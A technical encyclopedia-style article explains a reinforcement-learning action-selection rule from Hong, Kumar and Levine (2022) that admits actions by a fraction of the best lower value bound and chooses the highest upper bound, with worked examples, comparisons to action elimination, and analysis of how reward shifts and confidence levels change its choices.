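# Safe policy extraction from upper and lower bounds on value functions

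## Value estimates, their uncertainty and the choice of an action

Safe policy extraction from upper and lower bounds on value functions is a rule for choosing actions. It discards every action whose cautious estimate of long-run reward falls too far below the best cautious estimate, then selects the remaining action with the highest optimistic estimate. *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kumar and Levine, 2022) proposed the rule for agents that first learn from a fixed record of past behaviour and may later keep learning by acting. The paper does not name the rule, but it can be called "the thresholded rule".

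The rule is a compromise between cautious and optimistic estimates. An agent that relies only on cautious estimates keeps to actions that its data cover well, and may never discover a better one. If it relies only on optimistic estimates, it will try actions that its data give it no reason to trust.

### States, actions and Q-values

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent, here a decision-making program, can learn from rewards. At each step the agent observes a state and picks an action, and the environment returns a numerical reward and a new state. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a patient's vital signs as a state and a choice of treatment as an action. A policy is a rule that maps states to actions.

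Rewards can arrive long after the action that earned them, so designers discount later rewards. They choose a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 and multiply a reward k steps ahead by $\gamma^k$. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected total of these discounted rewards when the agent takes the action and then follows a given policy. $Q^*$ is the Q-value when the agent acts optimally after that action. An agent with access to $Q^*$ could act optimally by taking, in every state, the action with the highest value, called the "greedy" action.

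The optimal values obey a recursive equation. If action a in state s pays r and leads to state s′, then

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. A Bellman backup computes a new estimate by putting current estimates into the right-hand side.

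A small example from Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, shows the arithmetic. Five cells stand in a column, and the agent can move up or down. The top and bottom cells end the episode. Entering the bottom cell pays 1 and every other move pays 0. Number the three inner cells 1 to 3 from the top, set γ to 0.9, and start with every estimate at zero. Repeated backups then give these values:

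| Round of backups | Cell 1, down | Cell 2, down | Cell 2, up | Cell 3, down | Cell 3, up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 1 | 0.81 |

The reward next to cell 3 spreads backwards one cell per round. In round 2, for instance, moving down from cell 2 gets a value of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The values stop changing after round 4, and "down" then has the highest value in every cell. If the discount factor γ were 1, moving up from cell 2 would be worth as much as moving down, because the agent could still reach the goal later and the delay would not lower the value.

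### Why a greedy agent goes wrong on a fixed dataset

These backups assume that the agent knows where each action leads and what reward it gives. Otherwise, the agent must learn from samples, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. In online learning, the agent gathers samples by acting. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the offline problem as finding the best policy possible from a fixed dataset, without collecting more data. The behaviour policy is whoever or whatever chose the actions in the dataset, such as the physicians whose treatment decisions it records. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) argues that most real problems are offline because experiments are often unsafe, illegal or costly.

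To do better than the behaviour policy, the agent has to act differently from it, so it needs values for actions that may be rare in the dataset. The new policy then leads to different states and actions from those in the dataset, a mismatch called distribution shift.

In the column of cells, suppose nobody in the dataset ever moved up from cell 3. A neural network trained on the data still returns a value for that move, say 1.5, when the true value is 0.81. The backup for cell 2 takes the maximum over the actions in cell 3, so it uses 1.5 instead of 1. Moving down from cell 2 then gets a value of 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, and moving down from cell 1 gets 1.215, even though the data may cover both moves thoroughly. The greedy agent moves back and forth between cells 2 and 3 and never collects the reward.

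An online agent would correct this overestimate by acting on it. Its first move up from cell 3 earns no reward and lands in cell 2, which lowers the estimate from 1.5 to 0.9 × 1.35 = 1.215. If each new estimate replaces the old one, a second trip lowers it to 0.98, below the estimate of 1 for moving down. The offline agent never makes those trips during training, so its estimate stays at 1.5. Levine and colleagues describe this as one of the largest obstacles to offline learning of this kind, because errors that an agent would correct by acting accumulate when it trains on a fixed dataset.

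This can happen even when the network's errors on unfamiliar actions are too high as often as they are too low, because taking the maximum selects the ones that are too high. The severity depends on how well the data cover the actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that fitted Q-iteration, which repeats the plain Bellman backup on a fixed dataset, works well when coverage is good and degrades as the gaps grow.

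Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measured how far policies drift from the data. They started several policies from the same initial network and defined a reference region meant to hold 95% of the actions of a policy that only imitates the dataset. After training, 6.8% of the imitating policy's actions fell outside the region, compared with 31.3% for a policy that copied recorded actions with extra weight on those with high estimated value, and 16.8% for one that directly maximised estimated value with a penalty for leaving the data. The actions outside the region also had higher estimated values. This is good evidence that value estimates lead policies away from the data, but it does not by itself show that the estimates were too high, since some of the unfamiliar actions may really have been better.

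A learned policy can reach states that differ from those in its dataset, just as it can choose different actions, and small errors then compound. Levine and colleagues restate a result about an agent that learns from a dataset in which every state is labeled with the correct action, so it needs no value estimates. If the agent errs with probability ε on states like those in the data, the best general bound on its expected number of mistakes over H steps grows as H²ε. If it can also collect correct actions for the states its own policy reaches, the bound grows only as Hε. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, H²ε is 100, which means a mistake at every step, and Hε is 1.

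### Missing data and random outcomes

Many offline methods, such as conservative Q-learning, counter overestimation by learning deliberately low values for unfamiliar actions. Hong and colleagues quantify this caution with probabilistic bounds. Their lower bound for an action is the largest number that $Q^*$ reaches or exceeds with probability at least 1 − δ, and their upper bound is the smallest number that $Q^*$ stays at or below with the same probability. The bounds would differ if the behaviour policy had produced another dataset of the same size, and δ limits how often they would be wrong across such datasets.

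These bounds therefore measure epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from having too little data. They do not measure aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the outcomes themselves. Take an action that pays 0 or 10 with equal chance. After ten thousand tries the agent knows its average payoff of 5 very precisely, yet still cannot predict the next payment. More data narrow the bounds and leave the gamble as it was. (A separate line of work, distributional reinforcement learning, models the spread of outcomes and, as Hong and colleagues note, captures only that.)

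This limits what "safe" can mean for the thresholded rule. An action that yields a reward of 100 with probability 0.99 and -1,000 with probability 0.01 has an average reward of 89. With enough data, its lower bound approaches 89 and exceeds that of an action that always yields 80. Ruling out the rare large loss requires changing the rewards or adding a separate constraint.

### A confidence interval from a mean and a count

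The simplest setting for such bounds has one state and K actions, a problem that statisticians call a bandit. The agent has tried an action n times and seen an average reward. Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, place the bounds at equal distances on either side of that average:

$$\text{mean} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\log(K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

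For rewards between 0 and 1, the width comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent samples is likely to stray from the true mean. Dividing δ among the K actions keeps the chance that any of the upper bounds is too low at δ or less, and the same holds for the lower bounds being too high. With two actions, δ = 0.05 and an observed average of 0.60, the interval shrinks like this:

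| Tries | Half-width | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| 400 | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 1,600 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

The half-width is proportional to one over the square root of the count, so halving it takes four times as much data. Increasing the certainty takes less extra data, since at 100 tries, cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.001 widens the half-width only from 0.14 to about 0.20.

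Hong and colleagues use a margin of the same form, where n is the number of times a state and action appear together in the dataset. Problems with many states are more complicated because an action's value also depends on the uncertain values of the states that follow it.

### Optimism and pessimism

Suppose the agent has tried action A 400 times, with an average of 0.60, and action B only 25 times, with an average of 0.55. The formula gives A an interval from 0.53 to 0.67 and B one from 0.28 to 0.82. A pessimistic agent compares the lower bounds and chooses A, while an optimistic agent compares the upper bounds and chooses B.

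If the agent has one choice left, it has little reason to try B, because B's observed average is lower and the agent can't use what it learns. With 10,000 choices left, it can use that information. If B's true mean is 0.55 and A's is 0.60, an optimistic agent will choose B a little over 400 times in total, both before and after B's upper bound falls to the level of A's, losing about 20 units of reward. If B's true mean is 0.70, the same agent discovers this and gains nearly 1,000 units over one that stays with A. The pessimistic agent stays with A in both cases and, since it never tries B, gets no data that could change its estimate of B.

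This is why researchers associate optimism with online learning and pessimism with offline learning. Steier explains the difference by coverage, since an online agent can extend its coverage by exploring, while an offline agent has only what the behaviour policy left and must guard against the gaps. In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) consider agents that will keep adapting after offline training. They argue that an action's absence from the dataset reflects a lack of knowledge and is not evidence that the action is bad. If a policy gives such an action almost no probability, it may have trouble recovering the action later, even when experience would have shown it to be useful. This is a position paper about what offline training should aim for, and it does not settle how much caution to give up.

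Sentenac and colleagues compare optimism and pessimism by regret, the reward lost relative to always taking the best action. In the worst case over all bandit problems, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the two principles do equally well when only one choice remains. Pessimism has an advantage only when the comparison is with the behaviour policy and the data are uneven. If every action has the same count, all the intervals have the same width and both principles begin with the action that has the highest average. Over long horizons, pessimism's worst-case regret grows in proportion to the number of choices T, while optimism's grows as √(KT) for K actions, so its loss per choice shrinks towards zero.

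An agent about to move from offline to online learning falls between these cases. It bases its first choices on the dataset alone, but it will keep acting long enough to benefit from what it discovers. The thresholded rule applies both principles, using lower bounds to determine which actions are acceptable and upper bounds to choose among them.

### Policy extraction

Policy extraction turns learned values into a rule for acting. Lin and colleagues write value estimation and policy extraction as separate functions. The first takes a dataset and returns value estimates, and the second takes the dataset and those estimates and returns a policy. The greedy rule is the simplest form of extraction. Many methods train values and policy together, but if the two stages are kept separate, one set of estimates can be used to extract several policies.

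The choice of extraction method has large effects. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, combined several ways of learning values with three ways of extracting a policy:

- imitating recorded actions, with more weight on those of high estimated value
- adjusting the policy directly towards higher estimated values, with a penalty for departing from the data
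- sampling candidate actions from an imitating policy and taking the one with the highest estimate

On a simulated running task, with the same value-learning method throughout, the three extraction methods had average scores of 71, 101 and 77 respectively. Direct adjustment matched or beat weighted imitation in 15 of 16 combinations of task and value-learning method. Park and colleagues conclude that the extraction step often matters more than the value-learning method, though it usually gets less attention.

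All three methods use a single estimate per action. The thresholded rule needs two, and the distance between them provides information that a single estimate omits. For example, an action with bounds of 0.5 and 0.6 has the same midpoint as one with bounds of 0.1 and 1.0, so a greedy agent that used only the midpoints would rank them equally.

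## The rule: the highest upper bound among actions with a good enough lower bound

Hong and colleagues state the rule in equation 9 of their paper. It has two parts. The first defines the admitted set, the actions that the agent may choose from in state s:

$$\mathcal{A}_\ell = \left\{a : \hat Q_\ell(s,a,\delta) \ge \beta \max_{a'} \hat Q_\ell(s,a',\delta)\right\}$$

The second selects one of them:

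$$\hat\pi(s,h) = \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_\ell} \hat Q_u(s,a,\delta), \qquad \delta \sim b(h)$$

Here $\hat Q_\ell$ and $\hat Q_u$ are the learned lower and upper bounds on $Q^*$, and the hats mark them as estimates from data. In each state the agent does the following:

1. It draws an error probability δ from b(h), a distribution over possible values of δ. The history h is everything the agent has observed since it started acting, and the agent uses it to update b(h).
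2. It computes both bounds for every action, using the same δ throughout.
3. It finds the highest lower bound in the state and multiplies it by β, a positive number that the designer chooses.
4. It discards every action whose own lower bound is less than this product.
5. It takes the remaining action with the highest upper bound.

Hong and colleagues propose this rule as an alternative to maximising the lower bounds alone, which they say "may lead to overly conservative behavior". They expect the upper bounds to matter most in online fine-tuning, when an agent continues to learn by acting after offline training, because they think existing offline methods explore too little to improve much then. Their theorems cover the lower bounds but not the rule itself. Hong and colleagues require only that β be positive and report no value for it.

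### An example with four actions

Suppose a state offers four actions, and the half-width of each interval is 15 divided by the square root of the number of samples. The dataset gives these estimates:

| Action | Samples | Average | Half-width | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 8.75 | 0.75 | 8.00 | 9.50 |
| B | 144 | 8.70 | 1.25 | 7.45 | 9.95 |
| C | 9 | 7.50 | 5.00 | 2.50 | 12.50 |
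| D | 900 | 5.50 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 6.00 |

An agent that compares averages chooses A, and so does a pessimistic agent that compares lower bounds. An optimistic agent uses the upper confidence bound algorithm and chooses C. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this algorithm to 1985 work by Lai and Robbins and describes it as sufficient for the best possible balance between exploring and exploiting in bandit problems. But on the next choice alone, C could be worth as little as 2.5.

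With β = 0.9, the thresholded rule requires a lower bound of at least 0.9 × 8.00 = 7.2. A and B qualify, and the agent takes B because its upper bound is higher. B's average is only 0.05 below A's, so the expected loss from trying it is small. The agent also learns more from B, since one more sample would narrow B's interval more than four times as much as A's.

Other values of β give other choices:

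| β | Required lower bound | Admitted actions | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 7.6 | A | A |
| 0.9 | 7.2 | A, B | B |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | A, B, D | B |
| 0.3 | 2.4 | A, B, C, D | C |

Raising β shifts the agent from optimistic to pessimistic behavior, but its choice changes in jumps. The agent chooses B for every β from about 0.32 to 0.93, and a small change at either end of that range switches it to C or A. At β = 1, only the action with the highest lower bound qualifies, unless there are ties.

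Admitting D at β = 0.5 doesn't change which action the rule picks. D's upper bound of 6.0 is less than A's lower bound, so D can never have the highest upper bound while A is in the set. C's interval is wide enough to give it the highest upper bound, so the rule picks C as soon as C's lower bound is good enough.

### A fraction or a fixed slack

The threshold is relative to the best action in the state. Mason, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Finding All ε-Good Arms in Stochastic Bandits*, argue for a relative standard in the related problem of finding every option that is nearly as good as the best. One of their examples is the *New Yorker* caption contest, in which the public rates captions from 1 to 3. In one week, 27 captions had average ratings within 20% of the best, and in another week 748 did. A fixed cutoff of 1.5 would have admitted captions within 30% of the best in the first contest,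 but only those within 15% in the second. States in reinforcement learning differ in the same way. A fixed minimum of 7 would exclude every action in a state where the best is worth 4, and might exclude none where all are worth more than 20.

Mason and colleagues define two versions of "nearly as good". In the multiplicative version, an option's true mean must reach a fraction 1 − ε of the best mean, which corresponds to β in equation 9. In the additive version, it must lie within a fixed distance ε of the best mean. Applied to the thresholded rule, the additive version admits an action if

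$$\hat Q_\ell(s,a,\delta) \ge \max_{a'} \hat Q_\ell(s,a',\delta) - \varepsilon$$

This variant is not in Hong and colleagues' paper. With a slack of ε = 0.8, the required lower bound in the example is again 7.2, so the agent still chooses B. Setting β to 0.9 allows a gap of 0.8 in a state where the best lower bound is 8 and a gap of 8 where it is 80, while a slack of 0.8 allows the same gap in every state. A fraction suits a traveller willing to arrive "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could", an example in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), while a fixed slack would suit one who can spare ten minutes.

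The additive version has the same form as a method in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) for agents with several goals ranked by importance. The agent keeps the actions whose Q-value for the first goal is within a tolerance τ of the best, then chooses among them by the Q-value for the second goal. Using the lower bound as the first Q-value and the upper bound as the second gives the thresholded rule with a slack ε. But Skalse and colleagues use the tolerance mainly to keep tied actions, and their main convergence theorem requires τ to be smaller than the smallest difference between the values of any two actions in a state. The thresholded rule needs a larger slack to have any effect. With ε below 0.55, B does not qualify and the agent chooses A, as a pessimist would.

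### Action elimination

An older way of using both bounds to discard actions is action elimination. Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning Problems*, credit the idea to MacQueen, who proposed it in 1966 for planning problems where the agent already knows how the environment works. They extend it to agents that have to learn this. Their agent keeps an action as long as

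$$\hat Q_u(s,a) \ge \max_{a'} \hat Q_\ell(s,a')$$

Elimination removes actions that almost certainly aren't the best. In the example the best lower bound is 8.0, so the agent drops D, whose upper bound is 6.0, and keeps C, whose upper bound is 12.5. The thresholded rule with β = 0.9 drops both because it removes actions that might be poor.

If all the bounds hold, elimination never discards the best action. *Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Bounds for Tabular MDPs via Adaptive Multi-Step Bootstrap* (2021) contains a short proof. An eliminated action is worth less than the highest lower bound, which is no more than the value of the best action. The thresholded rule can discard the best action even when every bound is correct, since C's true value could be 12.

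Elimination doesn't determine which of the remaining actions to take. Even-Dar and colleagues let the agent take any of them until the remaining intervals are narrow enough, then have it act on the lower estimates. *Lenient Regret and Good-Action Identification in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2021) describes an agent that tries the most uncertain remaining action, which here is C. For two actions, *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) has the agent alternate between them until one action's upper bound falls below the other's lower bound.

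The agent can lose a lot of reward through all this testing. Suppose that C's average stays at 7.5 and A's lower bound stays at 8.0. The agent can eliminate C only when C's half-width falls below 0.5, which takes more than 900 samples in total. Over the roughly 890 extra tries, the agent would lose about 1,100 units of reward compared with A's average. The thresholded rule avoids that loss, but if C were really worth 12, an agent that never tried it would lose more than 3 units on every later choice.

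Adding elimination to an optimistic agent doesn't make it more cautious. The action with the highest upper bound always survives, because its upper bound is at least as high as the upper bound of the action with the best lower bound. An agent that eliminates D and then picks the highest upper bound still picks C.

### The zero point of reward

A cutoff set as a fraction of the best value depends on where the scale starts. Suppose the best caption in a contest has an average rating of 2.0 on a scale from 1 to 3. A caption within 20% of the best needs at least 1.6. If the magazine had recorded the same opinions on a scale from 0 to 2, the best caption would have scored 1.0 and the cutoff would have been 0.8, which corresponds to 1.8 on the original scale. Fewer captions would then qualify.

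Reward functions have the same freedom. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, note that multiplying every reward by a positive number k and adding a constant b turns each optimal value $Q^*$ into

$$kQ^* + \frac{b}{1-\gamma}$$

and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. (The formula assumes a task that never ends. If episodes can end, the constant adds more to longer episodes and can change which actions are best.) With a discount factor of 0.99, which Hong and colleagues use for Atari games, adding 1 to every reward raises every Q-value by 100. Subtracting 0.1 lowers them all by 10.

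These shifts have no effect on which action is best or on how uncertain the agent is, but they change what the thresholded rule does with β = 0.9:

| Shift in every value | Lower bounds of A, B, C, D | Required with β = 0.9 | Choice | Required with ε = 0.8 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.00, 7.45, 2.50, 5.00 | 7.2 | B | 7.2 | B |
| −10 | −2.00, −2.55, −7.50, −5.00 | −1.8 | No action qualifies | −2.8 | B |
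| +100 | 108.00, 107.45, 102.50, 105.00 | 97.2 | C | 107.2 | B |

After the increase of 100, a gap of 10% is 10.8 units, which is more than the whole spread of the lower bounds. Every action therefore qualifies, and the agent picks the one with the highest upper bound, as a pure optimist would. After the decrease of 10, even A fails to qualify. The slack version picks the same action in all three cases because the shift cancels out.

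The slack version is sensitive to the unit of reward instead. If the designer multiplies every reward by 10, the lower bounds of A and B become 80 and 74.5, and a slack of 0.8 admits only A. Raising the slack to 8 restores the original rule. The fraction β needs no such adjustment. Each version is sensitive to one of the two changes, so a published value of β or ε has little meaning without the reward scale it was used with.

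Sun and colleagues recommend shifting rewards by a positive constant to make offline learning more cautious and by a negative one to encourage exploration online. They reason that a neural network's estimates start near zero, so raising the true values makes the estimates for unfamiliar actions too low. With a fixed β, the positive constant would also make the threshold easier to meet, which works against the intended caution.

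Another common shift is reward centering, in which the agent subtracts its estimate of the average reward from every reward. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) reports that this can substantially improve learning in tasks that go on indefinitely, especially when γ is close to 1. In one example, a loop of three states gives a reward of 3 on one step and 0 on the other two. With γ = 0.9, the values of the states are 11.07, 8.97 and 9.96. After centering, they are 1.07, −1.03 and −0.04. If these were optimal values, any correct lower bound in the last two states would be negative, and the rule with β = 0.9 would admit no action in either. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) also found gains from centering, with average improvements in reward per step ranging from about 9% to 158% on simulated robot-control tasks. These gains could be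 a good reason to center rewards, but the agent would then need the slack version of the threshold.

### When no action qualifies

The admitted set is empty whenever the best lower bound is negative and β is less than 1. Multiplying a negative number by such a β raises it, so even the action with the best lower bound falls short of the requirement. With a best lower bound of −2, a β of 1.4 gives the same requirement as a slack of 0.8, namely −2.8, but any β above 1 leaves the set empty in states where the best lower bound is positive. Only β = 1 admits any actions in both kinds of state.

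Hong and colleagues' setting allows negative values. They assume only that rewards are bounded in size, and in their Atari experiments they clip rewards to between −1 and 1. Pong, one of the games they used for online fine-tuning, gives a reward of −1 whenever the opponent scores. Equation 9 does not define an action when the admitted set is empty.

Lower bounds can also be negative when every reward is positive. If the dataset contained only two samples of A, A's half-width would be 10.6 and its lower bound −1.9. Even-Dar and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative, yet their lower estimates start well below zero and rise as data arrive. Negative bounds do no harm in action elimination, which compares the bounds directly without multiplying either. Under equation 9, however, they make the agent most likely to run out of admissible actions in the states with the least data.

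Raising negative lower bounds to zero doesn't solve this. If every action in a state with almost no data has a lower bound of zero, the requirement is also zero, so every action qualifies and the agent simply chooses the one with the highest upper bound.

Another remedy is to shift the values until they are all positive. *An ε-Best-Arm Identification Algorithm for Fixed-Confidence and Beyond* (2023) restricts its multiplicative version to positive means, and suggests adding a known constant where they might be negative. For rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no Q-value can be below −100, so adding 100 to every value is enough. But that same shift led the agent to choose C. For the agent to choose B after the shift, the designer would have to set β between about 0.95 and 0.99, a much narrower range than the 0.32 to 0.93 that worked before.

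A fallback action is simpler. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) describes a similar rule for several agents that learn together. Each agent takes the action with the highest upper bound among those whose lower bound is at least 1 − α times the reward of an existing baseline policy. If no action qualifies or the agent hasn't explored enough, it takes a conservative action guaranteed to meet the requirement. For the thresholded rule, an obvious fallback is the action with the highest lower bound. The slack version always includes that action, so it never needs a fallback.

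### How δ changes the choice

The error probability δ affects the choice too, through the width of the intervals. Suppose that the half-widths in the example correspond to δ = 0.05 and vary in proportion to $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}$, like Hong and colleagues' margin. Reducing δ to 0.001 then makes every interval about 1.5 times as wide, and raising it to 0.5 makes every interval about half as wide. The agent's choices are:

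| β | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | B | A | A |
| 0.9 | B | B | A |
| 0.5 | C | B | B |
| 0.3 | C | C | B |

Across this range, a smaller δ has the same kind of effect as a larger β. It widens the margins, which reduces every lower bound, especially for rarely tried actions. At δ = 0.001, C's lower bound falls to about −0.1 and A's only to 7.6, so C no longer qualifies even with β = 0.3.

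A purely optimistic agent favors C more strongly as δ shrinks, because C's upper bound exceeds B's by 0.6 at δ = 0.5 and by 4.5 at δ = 0.001. The thresholded rule instead disqualifies C when δ is small enough, because C's lower bound then falls below the threshold.

So a designer can't choose β sensibly without knowing which values of δ the agent will use. In equation 9, those values come from b(h) and vary as the agent acts. With β = 0.9, the agent in the example switches from B to A when δ falls below about 0.002. Two draws of δ in the same state can therefore lead to different actions, even though the agent has learned nothing in between.

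### What "safe" means here

Hong and colleagues call the admitted actions "safe", meaning that their lower bounds "are not too low". If the bounds hold and the agent acts optimally afterwards, the chosen action is worth at least β times the best lower bound. In the example, B is worth at least 7.2.

This is weaker than a guarantee that B is worth at least 90% as much as A, because the comparison is with A's lower bound and A's true value may be higher. If A is worth 9.5 and B is worth 7.45, both within their intervals, the agent loses 2.05 by choosing B, which is more than a fifth of A's value even though β is 0.9. Such losses can add up, since the agent applies the rule in every state it reaches.

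The standard also depends on the best lower bound in the state. If that bound is 1, an action with a lower bound of 0.9 passes, however bad a value of 0.9 would be for the people affected. Harm counts only as far as the reward function includes it. If a robot earns reward for speed and loses none for damaging its surroundings, a fast and destructive action can have a high lower bound.

Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, "safe" often means limiting a separate measure of harm. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier methods that maximise reward while keeping the expected value of a penalty signal below a set level. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines an upper bound on reward with a limit on a separate cost, measured by the average over the worst outcomes. During exploration it uses an optimistic, low estimate of that cost, which makes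 its agent more willing to try risky actions. The thresholded rule instead uses a pessimistic estimate, the lower bound on value, to decide which actions to admit. It has no separate cost to limit, so "safe" means only that the agent does not estimate an action to earn much less than the best cautious alternative.

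## How the two bounds are learned from a fixed dataset

Hong and colleagues learn the bounds for the thresholded rule with confidence-conditioned value learning (CCVL). CCVL takes δ as an input, so one trained network can return estimates for any δ between 0 and 1, whereas many cautious methods fix their degree of pessimism before training.

In symbols, the two bounds introduced earlier are

$$Q_\ell(s,a,\delta) = \sup\{q : \Pr[Q^*(s,a) \ge q] \ge 1-\delta\}$$

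$$Q_u(s,a,\delta) = \inf\{q : \Pr[Q^*(s,a) \le q] \ge 1-\delta\}$$

Here "sup" picks the largest number that qualifies and "inf" the smallest. Without them, minus one million would be an acceptable lower bound for almost any action.

### Updates based on counts

CCVL starts from the Bellman backup, computed from recorded transitions. This backup has two sources of error. The dataset contains only a limited number of samples of each action's rewards and next states, and the values of those next states are themselves estimates. CCVL deals with the limited samples by subtracting a bonus that shrinks as the count n grows. To allow for errors in the next state's values, it uses lower bounds there too. The target for the lower bound is

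$$y_\ell = \max_{\delta_1,\delta_2 \le \delta}\left[\hat{\mathcal B}\hat Q_\ell(s,a,\delta_2) - \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta_1)}{\max(n(s,a),1)}}\right]$$

and the target for the upper bound is

$$y_u = \min_{\delta_1,\delta_2 \le \delta}\left[\hat{\mathcal B}\hat Q_u(s,a,\delta_2) + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta_1)}{\max(n(s,a),1)}}\right]$$

Here $\hat{\mathcal B}$ is the backup averaged over the samples, and α is a positive number that the designer sets. Training moves each estimate towards its target by reducing the squared difference between them. Hong and colleagues print the updates (their equations 4 and 8) without the square brackets, so the upper target can also appear to subtract the bonus. Their proof for the lower bound uses the bracketed form, and the upper bound mirrors the lower one.

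Suppose γ is 0.9 and α is 2, and the dataset has 25 samples of an action, with an average reward of 1 and always the same next state. The agent is updating both bounds for δ = 0.1. The bonus is smallest when δ₁ is as large as allowed, so δ₁ is 0.1 and the bonus is 2 × √(log 10 / 25) = 0.61. The remaining choice is δ₂:

| δ₂ | Best lower bound in next state | Backup minus bonus | Best upper bound in next state | Backup plus bonus |
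|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.0 | 5.79 | 8.0 | 8.81 |
| 0.05 | 6.2 | 5.97 | 7.8 | 8.63 |
| 0.01 | 5.5 | 5.34 | 9.0 | 9.71 |

For δ₂ = 0.05, for example, the lower backup is 1 + 0.9 × 6.2 = 6.58, and subtracting the bonus leaves 5.97. This is the highest value in its column, so it becomes the lower target. The upper target is 8.63, the lowest value in its column. If the agent had set both δ₁ and δ₂ to 0.1, the targets would have been 5.79 and 8.81, so the search reduces the interval's width from about 3.0 to 2.7.

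The search is valid because a bound that holds with probability 95% also holds with probability 90%. It also can't loosen a target, since setting both values to δ is always an option. Hong and colleagues consider this an advantage over methods with a fixed bonus.

However, the search over δ₂ has no advantage when the estimates are in the right order. A bound that must hold more often should be lower, but in the table the lower bound for δ₂ = 0.05 is above the one for 0.1. Hong and colleagues prove that the finished lower bounds never fall as δ rises. Once the estimates have this property, δ₂ = δ is the best choice and the search returns the same target as a fixed bonus. The search therefore matters mainly for neural networks, whose estimates can be out of order. Even then, if the 6.2 is an overestimate, taking the maximum passes the error on, as in ordinary Q-learning.

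Every backup adds a bonus, so the intervals widen with the length of the task. If every action had a bonus of 0.61, the lower bounds would settle 6.1 below the values computed without bonuses when γ is 0.9, and 61 below when γ is 0.99. This makes negative lower bounds more likely in long tasks, and with them an empty admitted set.

Both updates apply only to actions in the dataset, so any other action has no target. Its estimate stays at its starting value if the estimates are stored in a table, and depends on generalisation from other actions if they come from a network. The "max(n, 1)" in the formula prevents division by zero but does not supply the missing target.

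### Replacing the bonus with a penalty

In an Atari game, an agent seldom sees exactly the same screen twice, so it has to estimate its counts. Hong and colleagues tried to estimate how often each state and action appeared together, but the estimates did not separate recorded actions well enough from other actions in the same state. Estimates of visits to states alone worked better. Their equation 5 therefore uses only the state count n(s), and replaces the bonus with a penalty adapted from conservative Q-learning. For given values of δ₁ and δ₂, training minimises the average of

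$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta_1)}{\max(n(s),1)}}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a,\delta)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal D}[Q(s,a,\delta)]\Big) + \frac12\Big(Q(s,a,\delta) - \hat{\mathcal B}\hat Q(s,a,\delta_2)\Big)^2$$

Here π is a policy that favours actions with high current estimates, and 𝒟 is the dataset. The full objective also includes a term that regularises π. The first part lowers the values of the favoured actions and raises those of recorded actions, more strongly in rarely visited states. The second part keeps the values close to their backups. Unlike the count-based update, this one can lower the value of an untried action.

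The proof in the paper's appendix shows the effect on each action. For fixed δ₁, δ₂ and π, the value that minimises the objective is

$$\hat{\mathcal B}\hat Q(s,a,\delta_2) - \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta_1)}{n(s)}}\left[\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)} - 1\right]$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy. Suppose the dataset has 100 visits to a state, with action X chosen 80% of the time and Y 20%, while π chooses each half the time. With α = 1 and δ₁ = 0.1, the square root is 0.15. Y's value falls by 0.23 and X's rises by 0.06.

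So the estimate for a common action can end up too high. Hong and colleagues therefore prove only that the highest estimate in each state is a lower bound on the state's true value, not that every action's estimate is a lower bound on that action's value. This guarantee suits the thresholded rule poorly, because the rule relies on the lower bound of every action.

The search over δ₁ and δ₂ maximizes the target in the count-based update but the loss in equation 5. A smaller δ₁ increases the loss whenever π's actions have higher values than the recorded ones, so the search tends to strengthen the penalty and lower the estimates. As printed, the formula has no maximum in that case, because log(1/δ₁) grows without limit as δ₁ approaches zero. Hong and colleagues say the search gives bounds at least as tight as those of conservative Q-learning, but this does not follow from the printed formula.

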